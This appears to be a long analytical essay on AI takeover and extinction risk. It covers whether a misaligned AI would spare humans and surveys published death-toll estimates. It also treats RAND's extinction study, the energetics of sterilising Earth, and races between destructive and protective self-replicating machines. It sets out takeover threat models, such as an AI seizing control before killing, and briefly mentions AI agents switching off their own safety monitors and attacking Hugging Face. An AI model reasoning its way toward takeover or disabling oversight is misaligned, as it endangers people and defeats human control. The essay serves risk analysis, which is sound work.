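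The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep living on their land. Freedonia might gain more by taking the land than by trading with its owners, and Ricardo's law does not cover that choice. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work sometimes earned less than their hay cost, and many were slaughtered. A superintelligence could almost certainly get more out of Earth's sunlight than people could offer for it. It therefore seems to me that people could not earn a living by trading with an indifferent AI, and that any trade that saved them would need a buyer who cared about them.

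The buyer might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets millions of years later. An AI that expected such a meeting could keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, and sell them to aliens who felt sorry for them. Soares finds this plausible, although he counts most versions of it as death. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that sparing people might also help an AI's reputation, because an alien AI would be more cautious about dealing with one that had betrayed its makers, and keeping them alive would take few resources. Another replied that an AI would see humans as a kind of rock, unable to negotiate, so destroying them would reveal nothing about how it treats real partners.

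Some hopes depend on acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that can never communicate or affect each other. Each agent predicts what the other would do and does something the other wants, expecting the same in return. For example, a civilisation that kept control of its AIs in some unreachable part of the universe might use some of its resources for whatever a misaligned AI values, in return for such AIs sparing the people they defeat.

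A related idea is that a successful civilisation could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has taken over, and reward it for behaving kindly. An AI that really had taken over could not rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare people because it would give up very little by doing so and might gain a substantial reward.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (So8res) rejects the idea that agents who reason in this way will be friendly to everyone. He argues that somebody still has to give the AI something it wants in exchange for saving humans. Anyone who could do so has countless other uses for their resources, and he asks why they would save humans rather than build giant gold obelisks. If kind aliens do trade for some stored human minds, he credits their compassion, and he thinks counting on them amounts to giving up.

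Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's notes that a tiny fraction of powerful beings, each giving up a modest amount of resources, would be enough to keep humans alive. He thinks some powerful beings very likely care whether creatures like us survive, but he is less sure that an AI would accept this kind of trade. One of his readers put the total chance that an AI cares even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with about 1 per cent from preferences acquired in training, 1 per cent from acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10 per cent from trade with aliens. The aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy creatures of another kind could not make up for it. This requirement is a strong objection to both kinds of trade. Greenblatt's optimism partly depends on a taste for preserving whatever already exists, which is common among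 humans but may be rare elsewhere.

### Does a slight preference buy anything?

Another reader objected that an AI that cares slightly about people would not necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety or get tired of peaches. They don't spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the universe may also contain whole galaxies that the AI would like to use for something else.

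The reader who gave the low estimate described an AI that loses one point for every living human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader expected this AI to keep people alive, since eight million stars are worth far more than our solar system. But suppose the AI can reach about 20 billion galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each, and loses one part in 5 billion of them for each year it waits. It would then lose about four galaxies a year, or 12,000 stars a second, so it would accept a delay of only about 11 minutes to avoid killing everyone. By contrast, an AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it owned could wait more than five years, and one willing to give up a trillionth could wait about two days.

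Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a small share of resources. He thinks this way of caring is natural, because even people with rather utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would not care in this way. The critic thought such AIs more likely, given how developers train them. If so, the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources fails for many AIs that do, in some sense, prefer people to live. People's safety depends on the AI having a rule against killing or a fixed share of resources set aside for kindness, and a mild liking for humans may provide neither.

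### Impatience, rivals and shelters

A month's delay is a tiny loss only for a patient AI. Suppose an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the value of what it gets by about one part in 1,200, which is some 50 million times the loss from galaxies that move out of reach in that month. Redwood Research's notes list impatience among the main reasons why a small motive to spare people might not be enough, but Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over. Much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they had won, and they would have more reason to accept a quick deal with people.

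Competition between AIs can have the same effect, because an AI that paused for a month could lose much of its share. If the rivals can make agreements, and at least one of them raises the matter, they could all agree to pause and lose little as a group. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that AIs could negotiate a peaceful division of the universe and leave humanity out of it.

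An AI with enough motive to save people might still not save much else. Greenblatt imagines an AI that builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pauses while it moves everyone inside, and then boils the oceans. Keeping Earth livable, and doing most of the building in space, would delay the AI longer. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that delay at less than three years and probably less than one. By the calculation above, a three-year delay would lose one part in about 1.8 billion, so an AI willing to give up a full billionth could leave the planet alone. An AI willing to give up less might save only the people.

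Storing people as software might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has, though Greenblatt thinks rounding people up to scan their brains would take about as long as moving them into shelters. An AI could store the scans and never run them, which he counts as death. If an AI offers people a choice between a bleak shelter and a much richer life as software, many may choose the software, but one reader doubted this would be real consent. Another thought religious people in particular might prefer an ordinary death.

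### Two estimates of the death toll

Several people have used these arguments to estimate probabilities, but their estimates are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does.

His estimate in Redwood Research's notes begins with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough because of impatience, a race or irrationality. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. This lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20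 per cent to about 15. He then lowers the overall risk a little because some AIs may not want rapid growth, which leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

He makes rougher guesses about the other two causes:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% |
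| The takeover itself, if industry has not caused extinction | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent chance of extinction that Greenblatt gives. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. He doesn't show how he gets 35, but his earlier figures come close to it. Leaving out the extinctions, they imply that industry kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover about 21 per cent and an active wish to kill about 4 per cent. If these are independent, the share who survive all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96, or 64 per cent, so 36 per cent die. The total is then

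(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

which he rounds to 50 per cent of people dying, given a takeover.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. If we replace it with 15 per cent, the top of the sceptical reader's range, small motives protect people from industry in only 12 per cent of cases. Whether AIs would care at all therefore accounts for most of the gap between an even chance of death and near-certain death. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent, while Soares said he wasn't sure he would put more than 90 per cent on his view that slight caring would not keep people alive.

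Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes, expects a superintelligence to kill either almost everyone or almost nobody. He gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction, or of an outcome in which a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo. He gives 8 per cent to deaths of between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to deaths of less than 1 per cent. These figures cover all the ways superintelligence might turn out, including those without a takeover. To get a figure for takeovers alone, he seems to leave out the last group and divide by the first two. If everyone in the first group dies, and half the people in the second, the result is

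(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

This method assumes that no takeover kills fewer than 1 per cent of people. Levin's 63 per cent could include some bloodless takeovers, in which an AI disarms everyone and then leaves them alone. If these made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given a takeover would fall from 89 per cent to 33/47, or 70 per cent. If they made up 29 points, the figure would be 50 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's. So the gap between 89 and 50 per cent may reflect disagreement about whether a bloodless takeover is possible more than about how deadly a superintelligence would be.

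Levin doubts that people would let factories slowly kill them without resisting. He argues that they would fight desperately if the oceans were boiling, and that either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. This is convincing for an AI that people could still hurt. But an established AI could disarm people instead, and moving them into shelters would remove most of their reason to fight.

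Other readers agreed with Levin that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would want to kill most people, perhaps with an engineered virus, as soon as robots could keep its industry running. Greenblatt replied that mass killing might provoke a stronger response, and that an AI whose power was growing anyway could do better by waiting. He also asked whether killing 90 per cent of people would help an AI much more than killing 30 per cent. He noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, although their leaders usually want a population to rule and an AI might not.

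Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they fail completely. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. If a superintelligence broke the hospitals, power grids, supply chains and armies, he expects nothing would be left to prevent total extermination. He compares this with air accidents. By his account, most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

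Collapses of this kind do happen, but they don't usually kill everyone. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, when medicine had almost no defence against it. Unlike passengers on a crashing aircraft, people live on different continents with separate food supplies, and some live far from any hospital or power grid. A failure of defences makes very large death tolls more likely, but an AI would still need another reason to kill the survivors. Levin thinks that reason might not be sensible, because he expects rogue AIs to be prone to delusion and malice, as he thinks current ones are when they defy people. Such an AI could set out to kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed the AI itself. Mythos 5's tendency to wrongly conclude that its targets were simulated gives this some support, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had an understandable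 aim.

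## How hard it is to kill everyone, and to sterilise a planet

An AI that wanted to kill the survivors of a collapse would still have to reach them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because even an unprecedented global disaster would leave people in scattered places and different circumstances, and some of them might adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why nobody would survive the disaster, as well as why nobody would stop it.

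### The RAND study

RAND is an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate, and counted only the death of the whole species as extinction.

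The world has a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of them. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team thought an engineered disease could probably kill an even larger share. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would need another way to find and kill them. The team could not tell whether disease was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out, according to The Sociable's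 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length.

Speeding up ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, and enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The authors called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, but they found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

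They concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. They also accepted that a capable attacker would probably combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so assessing each method separately somewhat understates the risk.

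AI's need for human maintainers is currently a serious obstacle to its killing everyone. Data centres depend on power stations, spare parts and repair crews, so an AI that killed most people too early would probably shut down before it reached the rest. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of argument, records one speaker's stronger claim that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself without human infrastructure, so a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI but leave some humans alive. The speaker may be right about the order of events, but a superintelligence would presumably understand its dependence and could wait until robots were able to do the repairs. Its dependence therefore protects people until then, and makes extinction less likely if an AI is too reckless to wait.

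### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three familiar methods. It accused the RAND team of trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than they are. One reader objected that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a single strategy that would work.

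It is reasonable to ask for a specific method, because nobody can estimate the difficulty of a method that nobody has described, or compare it with the available defences. One could also appeal to unknown methods to argue that a superintelligence can do anything. Still, an assessment of known methods cannot set an upper limit on what unknown ones could do. A chemist in 1900 who calculated the most energy that a kilogram of explosive could release would have been wrong by a factor of more than a million, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission.

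The Observatory also argues, without relying on unknown methods, that an AI could take control much as human conquerors have and kill everyone later, by any means and at any speed. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory to control it. By the Observatory's figures, the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. In the comments, a defender of the article points out that the AI would have billions of years to kill everyone.

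If an AI took control of the world before trying to kill everyone, most of RAND's requirements would become easy to meet. It would own the chemical plants and have nobody left to deceive, and it would probably have arranged its own maintenance before taking over. It would still need the aim of killing everyone, and Vermeer's team deliberately did not ask how likely that was. Their study is therefore decent evidence that an AI would struggle to exterminate people while it was still fighting them, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has already won.

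Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for historical precedents that might give a starting estimate of the risk, and also found AI control much more likely than human extinction. Depending on how he combined the precedents, the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 was about 0.03 to 4 per cent, while the average chance that AI controls the resources people now have was 16 to 26 per cent. He calls the exercise rough. One of his precedents is what happens to other species when a far more capable one appears. He estimates that between none and 67 per cent of them die out, with a weighted average of about 7 per cent. Humans rarely set out to exterminate the species they wiped out, so extinction does not always require hunting down the last individual.

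### The last few thousand people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on mostly short-term questions, and the rest were experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for two kinds of event. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and an "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing one median by the other gives a rough idea of how often the forecasters expected a catastrophe to go all the way:

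| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Disease | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Yet on their figures, an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because an AI can hunt down survivors. The forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the absolute numbers are badly out of date. The ratios may be less outdated, since the places where people can hide have not changed.

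Several teams thought the last survivors would be the hardest part of killing everyone. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Another doubted that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips would search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. A third compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose almost no threat to it.

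These arguments work against an AI that attacks people, but they are much weaker against one that changes the planet. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without concern for the effect on living things. Such an AI would not need to know where anyone lived. Distance protects people from bombs, infections and hunters, but not from a change in the atmosphere, which a village in the Sahara shares with Paris. This is probably why, of RAND's scenarios, the greenhouse one came closest to disproving the team's hypothesis.

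The tournament's definition of extinction also doesn't require every human to die. It would include a world with 4,000 survivors, although by Vermeer's estimate 4,000 people might be enough to revive the species. People who disagree about extinction may disagree less about disasters in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. They were closer on severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which could mean extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. The longer period must explain part of the difference between these two results.

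### Boiling the oceans

*Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, points out that Earth has been through cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if any had been alive. None of them came close to sterilising the planet. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017), which examines what it would take to kill all life, reports that the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs probably destroyed about three-quarters of all species, but that some 90 per cent of bony fish species survived.

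As their test case they chose tardigrades, microscopic eight-legged animals that can survive for a few minutes at −272 °C or at 150 °C. Most disasters would miss any that lived on the ocean floor. The loss of the ozone layer would not reach them, and life around volcanic vents does not depend on sunlight. Radiation strong enough to kill them through more than a few metres of water would boil the water first, and blowing away the atmosphere would take more energy than boiling the oceans. So Sloan and his co-authors calculated the energy needed to heat all the seawater on Earth by 100 °C, which is its mass times its heat capacity times the rise in temperature:

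1.35×10^21 kg × 4,184 J per kg per °C × 100 °C ≈ 5.6×10^26 J

Only 19 known asteroids are heavy enough to deliver that much energy in a collision with Earth.

An industrial civilisation could deliver it more slowly. As a piece of arithmetic, suppose that an AI's machines released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, about 1.2×10^17 W, and that none of this extra heat escaped. The oceans would reach boiling point after

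5.6×10^26 J / 1.2×10^17 W ≈ 4.7×10^9 s ≈ 150 years

Only some of the heat would escape. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that an atmosphere full of steam radiates only about 280 watts per square metre into space, over a wide range of surface temperatures. Earth now absorbs about 235 watts per square metre, and would absorb 470 if its heating doubled. At least 190 watts per square metre would remain, enough to heat the oceans to boiling point in under 200 years. This process is called a runaway greenhouse. Sloan and colleagues suggest that a sudden shock might start one with about a hundredth of the energy in their main calculation, though they say the details are unknown.

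Once the oceans reach boiling point, evaporating them takes roughly another 3×10^27 J, more than five times the energy needed to heat them. Taking the whole planet apart requires far more. For a ball of uniform density, the energy needed to lift all the material out of its own gravity is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For Earth that is about 2.2×10^32 J.

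| Task | Energy | Time at 1.2×10^17 W | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the oceans by 100 °C | 5.6×10^26 J | 150 years | 1.5 seconds |
| Heat them and boil them away | 3.6×10^27 J | 950 years | 10 seconds |
| Take Earth apart | 2.2×10^32 J | 59 million years | 1 week |

These times assume that the machines waste nothing, so real times would be longer. They also depend heavily on whether an AI's industry has spread beyond Earth. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could dismantle the planet quickly, but doing so would be impractical with only the sunlight that falls on Earth.

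### What would still be alive

Tardigrades are a poor test of whether all life on a planet is dead. *At the Edge of Survival*, a review of tardigrade stress tolerance, explains that their extreme resilience involves a dormant state in which metabolism stops until conditions improve. An animal that can survive a disaster for a few minutes cannot necessarily feed and breed in a sea that stays hot for centuries. *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade* (Sørensen-Hygum, Stuart and colleagues, 2018) reports that most research has concerned species from moist habitats on land, and that very little is known about how much stress marine species can tolerate. Animals would probably all die well before the oceans boiled.

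Some microbes would survive even if the sea reached 100 °C. In 2008 Ken Takai and colleagues reported that a microbe from a deep-sea vent grew at 122 °C under high pressure. In the same year Dylan Chivian and colleagues described a bacterium from water 2.8 kilometres down a South African gold mine. It lives without sunlight or oxygen, on chemicals that form when radiation from the surrounding rock splits water molecules.

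Rock also conducts heat very slowly. Heat takes roughly d²/κ to travel a distance d through it, where κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about 10^-6 square metres per second. It would therefore take about 30,000 years to travel a kilometre, and about 250,000 to reach the depth of the gold-mine bacterium. Even then, a surface at 100 °C might not sterilise the crust. Temperature rises by about 25 °C per kilometre of depth, so rock several hundred metres down would still be cool enough for microbes like Takai's. To kill them all, an AI would have to keep the surface much hotter than boiling water for hundreds of thousands of years.

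Cold would work even less well. If collectors around the Sun left Earth in the dark, the surface would freeze. But Sloan and colleagues think life could survive around volcanic vents for about a billion years on a planet that had lost its star, because the planet's interior would supply the heat.

### Which outcomes need intent

RAND's report says that none of its three scenarios could cause extinction by accident, and it is probably right about those scenarios. An AI that used bombs or disease would have to keep hunting for survivors after civilisation had fallen, even though they no longer threatened it. The report argues that the greenhouse scenario also requires intent, because an AI would have to hide what it was doing from people who could stop it. But after a takeover, nobody could stop it. An AI might then release greenhouse gases simply because it saw no point in containing them,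 or build until waste heat made the planet unlivable. Either could wipe out people and most surface life without the AI ever having aimed to do so.

An AI is less likely to sterilise a planet as a side effect of keeping industry on it. To produce enough heat, machines on the surface would have to survive temperatures well above the boiling point of water for far longer than humans have farmed. A sensible AI would move its factories into space long before that, and they would then stop heating the ground.

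An AI that dismantled Earth for its iron and silicon would kill every living cell, even if it had no interest in life, provided that it melted or refined the rock instead of just moving it. It would probably start elsewhere, because removing a kilogram of Mercury takes about a seventh as much energy as removing a kilogram of Earth, and asteroids take far less. But an AI that wanted as much material as possible would eventually dismantle Earth too.

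An AI whose only goal was to eliminate rivals would have very little reason to kill microbes. Bacteria cannot build a competing AI, and life on Earth took about four billion years to get from microbes to a species that might. To guard against that happening again, the AI could leave instruments in orbit and check on the planet every million years or so, using a tiny fraction of the energy needed to bake the crust. The slow work of killing the last microbes would make sense only if the AI aimed to end life itself, perhaps to prevent all future suffering.

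## The race between destructive and protective machines

Machines on Earth's surface would need more than a century to boil the oceans, but an AI that wanted to destroy life, or didn't mind doing so, might do it faster with self-replicating machines that fed on living things. These could multiply as bacteria do. Stopping them would require finding them, and having enough protective machines ready, before they became too numerous.

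*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, is about building things atom by atom with microscopic machines. Drexler feared that artificial "bacteria", tougher than natural ones and able to eat almost anything, could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario now called "grey goo". He proposed defending against it with "active shields", automated systems that would patrol the environment for dangerous self-copying machines much as white blood cells patrol the body for germs. Intelligent opponents would design threats to defeat a shield, so he suggested that its builders first run both sides of the arms race in a laboratory.

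Nobody has built a machine of either kind. Microscopic replicators can exist and spread around the planet, as bacteria do, but each species of bacteria eats only certain things and tolerates only certain conditions.

### Fast attacks run hot

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, asked how quickly physics would allow machines to convert everything living on Earth's surface into copies of themselves. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to do this might copy itself in about 100 seconds. Starting from one such machine, a population that kept growing at that pace would reach 10^15 kg, about the mass of all the carbon in living things, in a little over two hours.

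It could not keep up that pace, because building machines gives off heat. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in two kilograms of petrol. Releasing that much for every kilogram of life on Earth within two hours would burn the living matter before the machines could use it. He therefore calculated how long the last doubling, from half the biosphere to all of it, would have to take to keep Earth's average temperature below a given limit. In his simple model, the planet starts at 8 °C.

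| Average temperature of Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The attacker has to choose between speed and secrecy, because faster machines would be hotter and easier to find. Freitas judged that climate scientists would notice at once if warming reached about 4 °C. He estimated that the whole process would take about 20 months if the machines stayed within that limit, which he thought left plenty of time to respond.

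His own method suggests an even longer time. Once the machines reach the heat limit, they can build only a fixed mass per day in total, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The 20 months covers only the last doubling. The earlier ones would take 10 months, 5 months and so on, bringing the total close to 40 months. An attack that warmed the planet by no more than 4 °C would therefore take more than three years.

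An attack that was very hard to notice would be far slower. If the machines gave off heat no faster than humanity now uses energy, about 2×10^13 W, releasing the required 5×10^23 J would take about 800 years. The machines would consume about 6 trillion kilograms of living matter a year, while Freitas estimates that forests and oceans could replace at least 20 trillion. The attack might never finish, even if nobody fought it.

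The right-hand column of the table is much less comforting. Machines that wasted only a thousandth as much energy could complete the last doubling in 17 minutes without quite boiling the planet's water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he argued that natural enzymes, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. That is decent evidence about early machines, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could design after long research.

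Grey goo could cause human extinction, but even a completely successful attack would not sterilise the planet. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so Freitas expected replicators to leave most of the crust intact, and microbes deep underground, like the one in the South African gold mine, would probably survive.

### Attacks that give little warning

Machines that burn their food can be detected by the heat they give off. Freitas also considered machines that would float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and draw their power from sunlight, until they blotted out the Sun. These would give off almost no extra heat. He calculated that the cloud would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days, enough for existing instruments to detect, and all of it about three and a half hours later, at 2.0 days.

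He suggested that better dust monitors might detect the cloud when it had reached a hundred-millionth of its final mass. At the same growth rate, that would extend the warning to about 14 hours. His proposed defence was a fleet of airborne cleaning machines, stored at a million places around the world, which would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. The defence would work only if the whole fleet had been built in advance. Even then, the sky could go dark before the first sweep finished. That wouldn't have to be fatal, since people and forests can survive a few dark days, and the cloud would stop growing exponentially once it had used up the sunlight.

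Someone who only wanted to kill would not need to convert the biosphere. Freitas thought the hardest attack to stop would have two stages, in which the machines first multiplied quietly, then stopped copying themselves and started destroying. During the quiet stage defenders have several advantages, one of which is that breaking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction begins, the only advantage they fully keep is their preparation. Freitas therefore wanted defenders to find the machines early, which requires a huge amount of surveillance. He calculated that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 microscopic machines. They would fit into a cube 10 metres on each side and use about 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large nuclear reactors.

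The figures are small enough to make such a system seem feasible, but they depend on the inspecting machines working and recognising whatever they find. The machines would also have to do this in every living thing on the planet without harming it. Shortly after the paper appeared, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, though he had several concerns. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, another message in the same discussion, objected that the paper's battle plans weren't devious enough for a real arms race. It added that mass-produced jet fighters and nuclear weapons would probably arrive before microscopic weapons, so people might destroy themselves before they had to defend the forests.

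### Two exponentials

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders discover 1 tonne of hostile machines, which double in mass every day. These would reach 10^15 kg after 40 doublings, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. The defenders have 1,000 tonnes of protective machines ready, which double every 1.2 days. Assume for now that the side with the greater mass can stop the other.

After t days the attacker has 2^t tonnes and the defender has 1,000 × 2^(t/1.2). They are level when

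t × (1 − 1/1.2) = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

The attacker gains one-sixth of a doubling on the defender each day (1 − 1/1.2), so the defender's thousandfold lead, which is about ten doublings, lasts about 60 days. The attacker would need only 40 days to finish, so the defender wins. But if the defenders take ten days to respond, the attacker doubles ten times and reaches 1,024 tonnes. That eliminates the defender's lead, and the defender never regains it because the attacker grows faster.

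If the defenders wait d days before their machines start to multiply, and the starting ratio of their mass to the attacker's is R, their lead lasts

6 × (log₂ R − d/1.2) days

provided that the attacker does not overtake them while they wait. Changing the assumptions gives the following results, with all days counted from the discovery:

| Change to the example | Attacker would finish on day | Defender loses its lead on day |
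|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Stockpile of 10,000 tonnes | 40 | 80 |
| Stockpile of 100 tonnes | 40 | 40 |
| Defender doubles every 1.4 days | 40 | 35 |
| Four days' delay | 40 | 40 |
| Ten days' delay | 40 | 10 |
| Attacker found at 1 kg | 50 | 120 |
| Attacker found at 1 kg, ten days' delay | 50 | 70 |

The doubling time matters most. Doubling every 1.33 days instead of every 1.2 would hurt the defender as much as losing nine-tenths of its stockpile. Delay matters next most, since waiting four days also uses up the defender's whole margin. A bigger stockpile helps little, because ten times as many machines make up for only four days' delay. Early detection is more valuable, because it lets the defender delay ten days and still win.

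These results depend on the race being long. If the defenders could find and destroy the first tonne within hours, nobody would care how fast anything doubled. Freitas gives a condition for this. Attackers that each take a time τ to copy themselves add new machines at a rate proportional to their mass divided by τ, while defenders remove them at a rate proportional to the defenders' mass divided by the time each needs to find and disable one attacker. A fixed force of defenders can therefore hold the attackers steady if

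mass of defenders ≥ (time to destroy ÷ time to copy) × mass of attackers

Freitas expected that destroying a machine would be much quicker than copying one, in which case a small defending force could contain a large attacking one. But the defenders also need time to find the attacking machines. They have to protect the whole of Earth's surface, and a thousand tonnes of them spread evenly over it comes to about 2 grams per square kilometre. The attacker can choose where to start, and if it concentrates a single tonne in 100 square kilometres, it outweighs the defenders there by 5,000 to one.

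The defender also has to preserve the living things that the attacker can consume. In the original example, the protective machines would weigh over 10 trillion tonnes by day 40, more than twice as much as all life on Earth. If they reached that mass by consuming forests, they would destroy the life they were meant to protect. The defender must use other materials and limit the heat it produces, which is one reason to expect it to grow more slowly than the attacker.

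A shield that multiplied and hunted on its own would be dangerous too. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, argued in Wired in 2000 that nothing could stop Drexler's shield from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. Asking people to confirm each alarm would reduce that danger, but the defenders may not have time to do so against machines that double in number every day. An article on Nanotechnology Now concludes that there would be no time to verify an alarm, and that leaving the decision to a computer exposes everyone to its errors or malevolence. The worry about relying on a computer became more concrete in 2026, when AI agents switched off their own safety monitors.

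### Whether the defender can copy the attacker

In the example, the attacker grows faster only because of the numbers chosen. A well-equipped defender should arguably be able to keep pace. Mathematicians use a trick called strategy-stealing to analyse some games. If an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

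Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposed that whatever strategy an unaligned AI used to gain influence over the distant future, humans with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much, provided they had equally capable AIs that did what they wanted. If people and their AIs started with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. Both sides in the race would have the same doubling time, so a thousandfold lead would last for ever.

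Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in arguments, and recognised several ways in which it could fail. If people haven't worked out how to align powerful AIs, they can't use them to copy the strategy. People also care about things other than the distant future, which may give a one-time advantage to an AI that cares only about that. In the comments he added that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

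Wei Dai doubted that we should expect strategy-stealing by default, even with aligned AIs. He argued that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, and that people cannot knowingly adopt a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they wouldn't have to understand it. They could tell their AI to gain flexible influence and keep them in charge of it, and the AI would know as well as its rivals which resources were useful.

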